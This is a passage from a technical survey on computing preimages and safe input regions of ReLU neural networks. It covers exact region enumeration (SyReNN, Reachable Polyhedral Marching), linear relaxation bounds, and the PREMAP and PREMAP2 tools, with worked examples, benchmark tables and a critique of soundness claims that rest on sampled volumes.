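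The third problem is to list the regions themselves. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) call this task AllDNN-Verification and classify it as #P-hard in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that other researchers had studied the same task as computing the exact preimage.

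A list can also be too long to write down, whatever method computes it. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2025) describes a network with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each hidden layer. The first layer produces a zigzag function F that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 twice. Each further layer applies F to the previous result, which multiplies the number of straight pieces by four. With L hidden layers there are 4^L pieces and half as many peaks.

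If the postcondition is "output at least 0.5", the weakest precondition contains a separate interval around every peak. With ten layers, the network has only 40 neurons, but the precondition has 524,288 of these intervals. A polytope has no gaps, so each one can cover only one interval, and any list of polytopes that describes the precondition exactly must have at least 524,288 entries.

The other two problems are easy for this network. The input 0.25^L always gives an output of 1, so the set is not empty. The total length of the intervals is exactly one half for every L, because each straight piece covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and half of each piece qualifies.

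### Sign patterns that never occur

These worst cases give a misleading picture of ordinary networks, beginning with the figure of 2ⁿ. For a single layer, the boundary between "on" and "off" for each neuron is a line if there are two inputs, and a flat surface of one dimension less than the input space in general. Three lines in a plane create at most seven regions, although three neurons have eight sign patterns. In general, n neurons divide a d-dimensional space into at most

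C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. When n is much larger than d, this is roughly nᵈ/d!, which is far below 2ⁿ.

Later layers lose further patterns because earlier layers restrict their inputs. Huchette and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two layers of two neurons each. If both neurons in the first layer are off, the second layer receives (0, 0), and its biases of 4 and 5 turn both of its neurons on, so its three other patterns cannot occur. If exactly one neuron in the first layer is on, the second layer receives points on a line, which its two boundaries can cut into at most three pieces. The network realizes 10 of its 16 patterns.

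We get an upper bound for a deep network by assuming that every layer cuts each existing region into as many pieces as the formula allows. This bound is still very large because it must also cover networks like the zigzag. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) studies typical networks instead. It proves that for random weights and biases, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!. Here N is the total number of neurons, and T is a constant that depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how widely the biases are spread. This bound does not grow exponentially with depth. The paper's experiments suggest that the total number of regions is close to Nᵈ/d!, the figure for a single layer of N neurons.

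For a network of the size used in ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, these formulas give the following values.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All sign patterns | 2³⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Upper bound on regions | [C(50, 0) + … + C(50, 5)]⁶ | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| Typical number of regions | 300⁵/5! | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Typical number on a plane through the input space | 300²/2 | 45,000 |

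The low count is easiest to explain along a line, where a region ends when some neuron's weighted sum passes through 0. For one neuron to create many regions, its sum must cross 0 many times, which requires either very steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights. The ten-layer zigzag network has both, and its slope is at least 2.5¹⁰ (about 9,500) everywhere.

The theorem covers trained networks only if T stays moderate during training. Hanin and Rolnick tested this condition but did not prove it. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to memorize random labels for points in the plane, a task for which extra regions should be useful. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The networks started near that number and gained some regions as they memorized more, but the count stayed within a small multiple of its initial value. On images of handwritten digits, they counted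 regions along lines and found about 96, as predicted. All these counts come from lines and planes in the input space, so the evidence for trained networks in five or more dimensions is indirect.

According to Huchette and colleagues, later researchers obtained similar averages for maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several affine functions, and applied the results to data on a curved surface within the input space.

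The exact number of linear regions in a given network is hard to compute. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting them is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, and under standard assumptions no polynomial-time method can approximate the count within an exponential factor. The paper also identifies six definitions of a linear region in the literature. One network with six neurons has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions, depending on the definition, so published counts are not always comparable.

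### Half-spaces and vertices

An algorithm that visits only the regions that occur can be much faster than one that tries every sign pattern. Its speed also depends on whether it stores a polytope as a list of linear inequalities (the half-space representation) or a list of corners (the vertex representation).

If we have a list of a polytope's corners, we can check whether a neuron's boundary cuts through it by computing the neuron's weighted sum at each corner. The boundary cuts the polytope if the sum is positive at some corners and negative at others. Otherwise it does not, because the polytope is convex. If we have a list of inequalities instead, we have to solve two linear programs to find the largest and smallest values of the sum over the polytope.

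A polytope can have far more corners than inequalities, which is a drawback of describing it by its corners. A box with d inputs has 2d inequalities but 2ᵈ corners. With five inputs, there are 10 inequalities and 32 corners, but with 100 inputs, there are 200 inequalities and about 10³⁰ corners. Describing an unbounded polytope by its corners also requires a list of the directions in which it extends to infinity, while describing it by inequalities does not. In a plane, neither drawback matters much, because a bounded polygon has as many corners as sides.

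### SyReNN: cutting up a slice

SyReNN, a tool by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, in *SyReNN*, takes advantage of this by restricting the analysis to a two-dimensional slice of the input space. It stores each polygon as a list of corners in counter-clockwise order and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with one polygon, the slice itself.
2. Pass over affine layers, since they create no new boundaries.
3. At a ReLU layer, compute the weighted sums at the corners of each polygon.
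4. If a neuron's sum is positive at one corner and negative at another, find the points on the sides where it is 0 and cut the polygon in two there. Repeat with both parts until no neuron changes sign inside any polygon.
5. Continue to the last layer.

The network is then affine on every polygon. Cutting each polygon again along the boundaries of the postcondition and keeping the parts that satisfy it gives the weakest precondition.

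The earlier network computes y = h₁ + h₂ on the unit square, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first neuron's sum is 0, 1, 0 and −1 at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so SyReNN cuts the square along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In the lower triangle, the second neuron's sum is −1 at (0, 0), 0 at (1, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so the next cut runs from (1, 0) to the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). On the bottom triangle, y is 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at the other two corners. The postcondition y ≤ 0.5 cuts off the corner (1, 0) along the line from (0.5, 0) to (0.75, 0.25), which matches the layer-by-layer calculation.

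If no polygon needs cutting, the work at a layer is proportional to the number of polygons times the number of corners. In the worst case, every neuron cuts every polygon, so the work is exponential, but Sotoudeh and colleagues did not encounter this in practice. The estimate of 45,000 regions for a plane through an ACAS Xu network is consistent with this.

The slice does not have to be parallel to the input axes. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, Sotoudeh and colleagues used a triangle whose corners were three images of the number 5. Points inside the triangle are blends of these images, and the tool computed exactly where the network starts to misclassify them as other digits. The polygons are two-dimensional even though each image has hundreds of pixels. The method also works on slices with more dimensions, but the polytopes become more complicated.

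### The ACAS Xu experiment

Sotoudeh and Thakur first used this approach to map an ACAS Xu network's advisories for different positions of the intruder. They compared the result with preconditions based on DeepPoly, a method that computes linear bounds on a network's outputs. For a given piece of the input space, these bounds describe a set that contains all the network's outputs and usually some impossible ones. If everything in this set satisfies the postcondition, the piece belongs to the weakest precondition. Otherwise, the piece may still belong, but the method has to leave it out, so it produces an inner approximation.

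The linear bounds were too loose to give very useful preconditions, while the exact method found the weakest preconditions in seconds. This comparison favours the exact method because it was done on a two-dimensional plane. Linear bounds also work on five-dimensional boxes, where there are far more exact regions.

The exact map revealed faults in the network. For some intruder positions behind and to the left of the aircraft, the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder. In some small areas, it also advises a strong turn when a weak one would be appropriate.

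Each slice shows every position of the intruder, but only for one relative heading and one pair of speeds. Testing ten values for each of these three inputs would require 1,000 slices per network, or 45,000 for all 45 networks, and the slices would still have zero volume in the five-dimensional input space.

Good results on two slices also do not guarantee good results for the inputs between them. In the two-neuron network with the postcondition y ≥ 0.5, the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), on the slices x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, are good, but the input halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is bad. Finding no fault on any number of slices therefore does not prove that the network has none, although a single slice can prove that a fault exists.

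### Walking from region to region

Reachable Polyhedral Marching covers the full input space. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, store regions as inequalities and move from one to the next:

1. Choose an input at random and compute its activation pattern.
2. Write down the region's inequalities, one for each neuron, and the affine function that the network computes there.
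3. Use linear programs to find the inequalities that are not redundant. Each of these forms a face of the region.
4. Cross each face by flipping the neuron whose boundary it is, or several neurons if they share that boundary. This gives the pattern of the neighbouring region.
5. Repeat from step 2 for every pattern not yet visited, until there are none left.

Each region's contribution to the weakest precondition consists of the inequalities that define the region and those obtained by applying the rule for affine layers to the region's affine function.

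The backward procedure produces no usable result until it reaches the input layer, whereas marching produces finished polytopes from the start. The polytopes found so far always form an inner approximation of the weakest precondition, and a search for a violation can stop at the first one found. Vincent and Schwager's marching algorithm found unsafe inputs in ACAS Xu networks faster than a leading layer-by-layer method. Marching also needs less memory, because it can move each finished polytope to external storage and keep only the activation pattern in memory.

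A random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons has 166 regions, out of 1,048,576 conceivable sign patterns. The formula N²/2, where N is the number of hidden neurons, predicts 200. The largest example is a model of an aircraft taxiing on a runway, controlled by a network that processes camera images. It has about 100,000 regions, a hundred times as many as earlier methods for such systems had handled. The regions can also be used to compute invariant sets, which a closed-loop system never leaves once it enters them.

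Even a few hundred neurons can produce between 100,000 and a million regions within a chosen input set, and no known method predicts the number accurately without enumerating the regions. A whole ACAS Xu network has an estimated 2 × 10¹⁰ regions. Their activation patterns alone would fill about 750 gigabytes. Testing all 300 inequalities of each region for redundancy would require solving 6 × 10¹² linear programs, which would take one processor about 190 years at a millisecond each.

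### Cutting edges instead of regions

Neighbouring regions share edges, so a method that cuts one region at a time repeats some of its work. In the unit square, the first neuron's diagonal belongs to both the upper and the lower triangle, so SyReNN calculates its midpoint (0.5, 0.5) twice when it processes the second neuron. This repetition grows with the number of inputs, because an edge inside a d-dimensional space typically belongs to 2^(d−1) regions, or 16 with five inputs.

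*Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* avoids this repetition by cutting edges instead of regions. Each corner has a sign-vector, which records whether each neuron's weighted sum is positive, negative or 0 there. When a new neuron has opposite signs at the two ends of an edge, its boundary crosses that edge at a single point, which becomes a new corner. The new edges are then found by using the sign-vectors to identify which corners lie on the same face.

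In the square, the first neuron is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the diagonal between them becomes an edge. The second neuron is negative at one end of this edge and positive at the other, so a single calculation finds its zero at the midpoint. New edges then connect the midpoint to (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the second neuron is also 0. These edges complete the four triangles without the method having to cut any triangle.

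These steps apply the same simple arithmetic to many edges at once, which suits a graphics processor. On a consumer-grade machine, the method takes seconds for millions of cells, the pieces into which the neurons' boundaries divide the input space. It was developed for neural descriptions of shapes, where the inputs are usually the two or three coordinates of a point. However, it has to store every corner and edge, and their number grows with the input dimension, as the number of regions does.

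## Approximations from linear bounds

Linear relaxation bounds a network's output without listing the network's linear regions. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above, and combines these lines into linear bounds on the whole network. These bounds take far less computation than an exact answer, and they give polytopes that lie inside the weakest precondition or contain it.

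### Linear bounds on one ReLU

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. In both cases it is stable and needs no approximation. It is unstable if l < 0 < u.

The function max(0, z) is convex, so its graph between l and u lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Below the graph, any line αz with a slope α from 0 to 1 will do, because αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. Hence

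αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Its error is largest at z = 0, where the line gives 0.5 and the ReLU gives 0. In general, the largest error is −ul/(u − l), which approaches 0 as l or u approaches 0.

The slope α can be chosen freely. The area between the two lines is (u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2, which is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and at α = 0 if it is smaller. DeepPoly chooses its slope by this rule, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains. The upper line and the lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1 enclose the graph in a triangle, which *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) credits to Ehlers (2017). A linear-programming solver can use all three sides at once. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) lists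 linear programming as an alternative to the procedure below, which takes less computation and uses one lower line per neuron.

### Bounds on a whole network

To find a linear upper bound on an output y, we work backwards:

1. Write y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each of those outputs by a line in the neuron's own sum z. Use the upper line if the output has a positive weight and the lower line if it has a negative weight. For a stable neuron, use its exact formula.
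3. Substitute the affine formula for each z in terms of the layer before. This step loses nothing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

For a lower bound, the two lines swap roles in step 2.

Step 2 requires the limits l and u of every unstable neuron. We can compute them with the same procedure, replacing y with the neuron's sum, if we process the layers from first to last. The procedure yields an affine function of the input, which we then turn into a number. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) states that, for a box of inputs, the function is largest when every input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and every input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit.

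Take the two-neuron network again, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ + h₂ on the unit square. Both sums range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. Their upper lines give

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5,

and lower lines of slope 1 give y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1.

### From bounds to polytopes

Each inequality of the postcondition can be written as gₖ(x) ≥ 0, where an extra affine layer at the end of the network computes gₖ. Linear relaxation gives affine functions Lₖ and Uₖ with Lₖ(x) ≤ gₖ(x) ≤ Uₖ(x) for every x in the region.

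If every Lₖ(x) is at least 0, then so is every gₖ(x), and x satisfies the postcondition. The inequalities Lₖ(x) ≥ 0 therefore define an inner approximation. Conversely, if x satisfies the postcondition, then every gₖ(x) is at least 0 and so is every Uₖ(x). The inequalities Uₖ(x) ≥ 0 therefore define an outer approximation. Both sets are polytopes, and their definitions also include the region's inequalities, because the bounds hold only inside the region.

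In the example, the postcondition is y ≤ 0.5, so g = 0.5 − y, and the exact set is the hexagon of area 11/16. The upper bound on y gives L = −x₁, so the inner approximation is x₁ ≤ 0, which is the left edge of the square and has area 0. The lower bound on y gives U = 1.5 − 2x₁, so the outer approximation is x₁ ≤ 0.75, which has area 3/4.

Other slopes give other outer approximations. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the condition is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5. With the slopes reversed, it is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. Each condition holds on a region of area 7/8. Both are valid, so we can intersect them with x₁ ≤ 0.75, which gives exactly the hexagon. This works because y is the largest of the four affine functions that slopes of 0 and 1 produce, so y ≤ 0.5 holds when all four are at most 0.5. This property generally fails with negative output weights or further layers.

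The inner approximation cannot be improved in the same way, because the ReLU has only one best upper line and α does not appear in L. The bound also gives only one inequality per output condition, while describing the hexagon takes three in addition to the sides of the square, so a better inner approximation requires smaller regions.

### Splitting the region

Suppose we split the square at x₁ = 0.5. In the left half, both sums range only from −1 to 0.5, so the upper line becomes (z + 1)/3 and the bound becomes y ≤ (2x₁ + 1)/3. This bound is at most 0.5 when x₁ ≤ 0.25, which gives an area of 1/4. In the right half, the bound is y ≤ 4x₁/3, which is at most 0.5 only when x₁ ≤ 0.375. No point in the right half satisfies this, so the total area is 1/4.

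A second cut at x₂ = 0.5 has a larger effect. In the bottom left quarter, x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 1, so the second neuron is always off and the bound on y stays at or below 0.5. By symmetry, the bound also stays at or below 0.5 in the top left quarter, where the first neuron is always off. The two right quarters each add 1/24.

We can also split by whether a neuron is off or on. Where the first neuron is off, y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the approximation contains the whole left triangle, with area 1/4. Where it is on, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ exactly and only the second neuron needs a relaxation. The condition becomes 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which adds a triangle of area 1/12. Splitting on both neurons removes all relaxation and gives the exact set.

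| Pieces | Area of inner approximation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0 | 0% |
| Two halves, cut at x₁ = 0.5 | 1/4 | 36% |
| First neuron on or off | 1/3 | 48% |
| Four quarters | 7/12 | 85% |
| All four activation patterns | 11/16 | 100% |

The parent region's bounds remain valid on both parts after a split. A method can therefore keep the old bounds wherever the new ones are worse, so the approximation never has to shrink.

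### How PREMAP chooses its splits

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates this process for both kinds of approximation. The tool keeps a list of disjoint regions, each with its own polytope. In every round it picks a region, cuts it in two and computes new bounds for both parts. The user can stop it at any time and take the union of the current polytopes.

For an inner approximation, PREMAP next splits the region with the largest gap between the volume of good inputs and the volume of the polytope. Exact volumes take a lot of computation, so the tool estimates them by drawing random inputs from the region and counting how many are good and how many lie in the polytope. After the cut at x₁ = 0.5 in the example, the gap is 1/4 in the left half and 3/16 in the right half, so PREMAP splits the left half next.

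For an input split, PREMAP halves the region along one input, which it chooses by trying every input and comparing the resulting polytopes. Comparing volumes alone often fails early on, when the polytopes are empty whichever input PREMAP cuts, so it also partly counts sampled points that narrowly miss the polytope. On three control tasks, this change reduced the number of polytopes in the inner approximations by 43.6 per cent on average and the time by 51.0 per cent.

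Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, since one split can stabilise many neurons. It is infeasible for an image of 784 pixels, where halving every pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. For such networks, the tool splits on the sign of an unstable neuron, giving priority to the neuron that divides the sampled inputs most evenly.

### Optimising the bounds for volume

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the slopes can be tuned. PREMAP tunes them to enlarge an inner approximation or shrink an outer one, whereas a verifier would tune them to improve the bound at the worst input. PREMAP uses a separate set of slopes for each inequality of the postcondition.

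The tool estimates the volume from the share of sampled points in the polytope. This share changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The tool therefore replaces the yes-or-no test for each point with a smooth function, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the smallest of the bounds Lₖ at that point. It also replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can improve the slopes. Poor samples can lead to poor slopes and a small polytope, but the polytope never contains bad inputs.

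Splitting on a neuron provides another parameter to tune. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1:

h = max(0, x), y = h + max(0, h − 0.25), with the postcondition y ≤ 0.3.

Splitting on the second neuron gives one part where that neuron is off. There, h is at most 0.25 and y equals h, so every input is good. Linear relaxation misses most of these inputs because it bounds h above by (x + 1)/2, which is at most 0.3 only for x ≤ −0.4, while the part extends to x = 0.25.

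The relaxation has forgotten that h ≤ 0.25. We can restore this fact by adding a multiple of 0.25 − h, which is never negative in this part:

y ≤ h + β(0.25 − h) for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 1, h cancels before any relaxation, which leaves y ≤ 0.25 and proves that the whole part is good. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, and PREMAP optimises it together with the slopes. This multiplier can help only if relaxed neurons come before the split neuron. If the split neuron is in the first hidden layer, the added term is already affine in the input, so it only loosens the bound at every point.

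### Splits on deeper neurons

In this small network, the second neuron is off exactly when x ≤ 0.25. For a neuron deep inside a large network, the condition "this neuron is off" is not a linear inequality in the input, so it cannot define a side of a polytope. Zhang and colleagues use a linear bound on the neuron's sum instead. They add that any linear function between the lower and upper bounds gives a valid dividing plane for disjoint polytopes.

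Disjoint pieces do not guarantee an inner approximation. In the example, the constant −0.25 is a valid lower bound on h − 0.25, because h is never negative. Since this constant is negative everywhere, using it as the dividing plane would place the whole domain in the "off" part. The bound y ≤ 0.25 would then admit x = 1, whose output is 1.75.

To guarantee containment, the "off" piece must require the upper bound on the sum to be at most 0, and the "on" piece must require the lower bound to be at least 0. These conditions can exclude inputs that belong in the pieces. In the example, the upper bound is x/2 + 0.25, so the "off" piece shrinks from x ≤ 0.25 to x ≤ −0.5. The alternative is to run the network on the input as far as the split neuron and check the actual sign of the sum. The pseudocode of PREMAP2, the successor by Björklund and colleagues, defines its pieces this way. These pieces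 don't exclude any inputs that belong in them, but they are not always polytopes in the input space.

### PREMAP against exact computation

Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on two small tasks, a parking task and VCAS. In the parking task, a network receives a position in a square and chooses one of four parking lots. The network has 20 hidden neurons, described as two layers of 10 in the paper's running example and as one layer of 20 in its appendix. VCAS is a relative of ACAS Xu that gives vertical instead of horizontal advice. It consists of nine networks, each with four inputs, nine outputs and one hidden layer of 21 neurons.

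| Task and method | Polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, exact | 13 | 1 | 3,175 |
| Parking, PREMAP inner | 4 | 0.945 | 1.1 |
| Parking, PREMAP outer | 4 | 1.081 | 1.1 |
| VCAS, exact | 131 | 1 | 6,363 |
| VCAS, PREMAP inner | 15 | 0.908 | 10.8 |
| VCAS, PREMAP outer | 1 | 1.041 | 1.0 |

These figures are averages over four postconditions for parking and nine networks for VCAS. Marzari and colleagues repeated the VCAS comparison on their own machine and got similar results, with the exact method taking 6,352 seconds and PREMAP taking 12.8.

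The speed-up over the exact method is about 2,800-fold for parking and 590-fold for the inner approximation on VCAS, but the exact method is a weak baseline. Its running time doubles from 20 neurons to 21, and comes to 3.0 milliseconds per sign pattern in both cases (2²⁰ and 2²¹ patterns), which suggests that the program tries every pattern. Most of these patterns never occur. A single layer of 20 neurons divides a plane into at most 211 regions, and the limit for VCAS, where the experiment fixes one of the four inputs, is 1,562. A method that moves from one region to the next would check far fewer patterns on both tasks, but the comparison does not include one.

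### Controllers and images

The exact method cannot handle the next three networks. They balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole), land a spacecraft (Lunarlander) and guide an aircraft towards its leader (Dubinsrejoin). Cartpole has four inputs and the others have eight. The first two networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and the third has two layers of 256. Zhang and colleagues set a target coverage of 0.75 for inner approximations and 1.25 for outer ones. PREMAP reached both targets in every test, and the table gives the results for the largest input regions.

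| Task | Inner: polytopes | Inner: time (s) | Outer: polytopes | Outer: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 66 | 31 | 22 | 11 |
| Lunarlander | 97 | 76 | 90 | 72 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 677 | 590 | 43 | 42 |

Higher targets cost more. When Marzari and colleagues asked PREMAP for 0.90 on Dubinsrejoin, it had reached 0.787 after 656 seconds and 1,002 polytopes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested INVPROP, which uses the output condition to tighten the bounds inside the network. On the parking task, INVPROP gave the better outer approximation, with a coverage of 1.059 in 0.8 seconds. PREMAP was faster on the controllers. For the inner approximation on Dubinsrejoin, it reached a coverage of 0.765 with 20 polytopes in 13 seconds, while INVPROP reached 0.441 with 295 polytopes in 361 seconds. For the outer approximation on Cartpole, INVPROP took 225 seconds against PREMAP's 6 but produced a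 tighter set, with a coverage of 1.119 against 1.242.

Neuron splitting usually needs more polytopes than input splitting on these tasks. A small Cartpole region took 106 with neuron splitting and 3 with input splitting. Neuron splitting can still be faster, because input splitting tries out every input before each cut. On Lunarlander, neuron splitting produced 134 polytopes in 14 seconds, while input splitting took 35 seconds to produce 36.

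The image experiment used a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the domain contains all images that differ from a given image by at most a set amount in each pixel. The task is to find the part of this domain that the network classifies correctly.

| Largest change per pixel | Without multipliers | With multipliers |
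|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | coverage 1.0, 2 polytopes, 3 s | coverage 1.0, 2 polytopes, 3 s |
| 0.07 | 0.752, 247 polytopes, 131 s | 0.756, 40 polytopes, 29 s |
| 0.08 | 0.751, 522 polytopes, 306 s | 0.751, 290 polytopes, 218 s |
| 0.09 | 0.165, 733 polytopes, 507 s | 0.751, 563 polytopes, 366 s |

The growth from row to row is small compared with the domain's growth. Going from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the domain's volume by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵², if no pixel reaches the end of its range. The multipliers matter most in the last row, where PREMAP misses its target without them. They made almost no difference for outer approximations, because the optimised values of β stayed close to 0.

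Patches are harder for PREMAP. The pixels in a small rectangle can take any value while the rest of the image stays fixed. A single polytope covered all 3 × 3 patches in the centre of the image, but for 4 × 4 patches coverage reached only 0.427 with 678 polytopes. In a corner, coverage was 0.861 for 7 × 7 patches and fell to 0.214 for 8 × 7. A possible reason, suggested in the paper, is that central pixels influence the output more and so leave more neurons unstable.

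### PREMAP2 and convolutional networks

A convolutional network has far more unstable neurons than a fully connected one, even when it has fewer weights. The first layer of the convolutional network Björklund and colleagues tested has 28,800 ReLUs for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. PREMAP2 deals with the larger number of unstable neurons mainly by making each split more effective.

The biggest gain came from a new rule for choosing which neuron to split. PREMAP favors neurons that divide the samples evenly, but an even division doesn't indicate how much the bounds will improve. PREMAP2 scores each neuron by how much error its relaxation adds to the final bound. The score combines four measures of this error, with weights chosen by testing many random combinations.

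PREMAP2 also benefits from two shortcuts based on sampled inputs. If no sample in a piece is good, it leaves the piece out of the inner approximation without computing bounds for it. If all samples in a piece are good, it keeps the whole piece in the outer approximation. A wrong guess reduces the inner approximation's coverage or makes the outer approximation looser, but containment still holds.

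A third change uses a split to tighten the limits on the input. In the one-input example, the lower line of slope 1 gives h ≥ x, so if h − 0.25 is negative, x must be below 0.25. With this new limit, the upper line for h becomes (x + 1)/5, which is at most 0.25 throughout the part, so the whole part is provably good without a multiplier. In the authors' tests, this step helped only a little because it takes time itself, and they suggest switching it off for larger networks.

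PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a piece has too few. PREMAP draws one large set at the start and divides it at every split, so pieces produced by many splits end up with hardly any samples.

Both tools then had ten minutes per problem on traffic-sign images with patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in random places. The target was 0.9 for inner approximations. The convolutional network had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and PREMAP was adapted to run on it.

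| Network | PREMAP: share completed | PREMAP2: share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, all problems | 50% | 85% |
| Fully connected, hard problems | 32% | 79% |
| Convolutional, all problems | 36% | 70% |
| Convolutional, hard problems | 30% | 68% |

A problem counts as hard if at least one of the tools in the comparison had to split. Since each pixel has three colour values, these patches leave between 27 and 108 inputs free, far fewer than the 3,072 in the whole image. The outer approximations are not very informative here because patches seldom change the network's answer, so the whole domain is often within 10 per cent of the exact set.

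On the controllers, PREMAP2's advantage over PREMAP depends on the kind of split. With neuron splits only, PREMAP's inner approximation reached a coverage of 0.266 on Cartpole in ten minutes, while PREMAP2's reached 0.776 in 21 seconds. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP's coverage after ten minutes was 0 and PREMAP2's was 0.465. With input splits, however, PREMAP reached 0.751 in about three minutes on a Dubinsrejoin region of the same size, so it remains competitive for networks with few inputs.

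Björklund and colleagues also used both kinds of approximation together, on a small network that flags unusual inputs. They approximated the set of inputs that the network accepts as normal, which took 6.9 seconds for the inner approximation and 2.9 seconds for the outer one. Only inputs inside the outer approximation but outside the inner one remained undecided.

### Proved containment and sampled volume

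Linear bounds prove that an inner approximation contains only good inputs, but not how large it is. All the coverage figures above use random samples to estimate the volumes of both the approximation and the exact set.

The difference matters most when the coverage appears to be complete. For one digit image with changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, the verifier α,β-CROWN could not decide within its time limit whether the network was always correct. In 3 seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes that covered 100 per cent of the domain, "up to sampling error". If they really covered everything, they would prove the property, but the samples can't establish that they do. If 2,000 samples contain no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that failures make up less than 0.15 per cent of the volume, whereas a verifier has to rule out even a single failure.

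Quantitative verification checks whether at least a share p of the input domain, measured by volume, satisfies the postcondition. An inner approximation can prove this, because the weakest precondition contains it and so fills at least as large a share of the domain. The polytopes in the approximation are disjoint, so its volume is the sum of theirs. PREMAP's algorithm refines the approximation until its share reaches p and then returns "true". If it has split on every unstable neuron without reaching p, it returns "false".

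Zhang and colleagues state that this algorithm is sound, and that it is also complete with neuron splitting. Their soundness proof assumes that the exact volume has reached the threshold, but the algorithm as printed in 2025 compares an estimate with the threshold. In their 2023 paper, they wrote that sampled estimates "cannot provide a sound guarantee", and their algorithm computed the exact volume whenever the estimate reached the threshold. Without this second check, the algorithm can be wrong whether it returns "true" or "false".

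Sampling error can easily make the check return "true" when it shouldn't. Suppose the approximation actually fills 89.7 per cent of the domain and p is 90 per cent. An estimate from 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so it reaches 90 per cent about one time in six. Repeating the check after every round gives more chances for a wrong "true".

Three results in the 2025 paper use a threshold of p = 0.9. For VCAS, the share was 90.8 per cent after 5.6 seconds with 6 polytopes, and the 2023 paper reports the same figure as an exact volume. The 2025 paper reports 90.0 per cent for both Cartpole, which took 12 seconds, and Lunarlander, which took 429. An exact calculation is most necessary for these two because their shares are right at the threshold. It is feasible for a modest number of polytopes with few inputs, but not for images with hundreds of inputs.

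PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It resamples its samples about a thousand times, recalculates the volumes each time, and reports the range containing most of the results. Pieces from the same split share the same resamples so that their errors combine correctly. With 2,000 samples per piece, most of the 90 per cent intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

The interval shows the user how much the estimate might vary, but it isn't a proof. Even a correct 90 per cent interval misses the true value one time in ten. If every sample in a piece is good, every resample is too, and the interval shrinks to a single point even though the piece may still contain bad inputs. The tool also uses the same samples to optimise its bounds and then to estimate the volume, which makes the estimate slightly optimistic, and resampling can't detect this bias. Björklund and colleagues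 checked that their volume estimates fell inside the intervals at least 90 per cent of the time, but they didn't compare the intervals with exact volumes in this check. Drawing new samples after the polytopes are final would avoid the bias.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) shows that limits on volumes can be proved, by computing guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability of an output. The method splits only along the inputs, so its pieces are boxes, whose probabilities are much easier to calculate than those of general polytopes. However, it scales poorly. On the traffic signs, it completed 13 per cent of the inner approximations for the convolutional network, while PREMAP2 completed 70 per cent.

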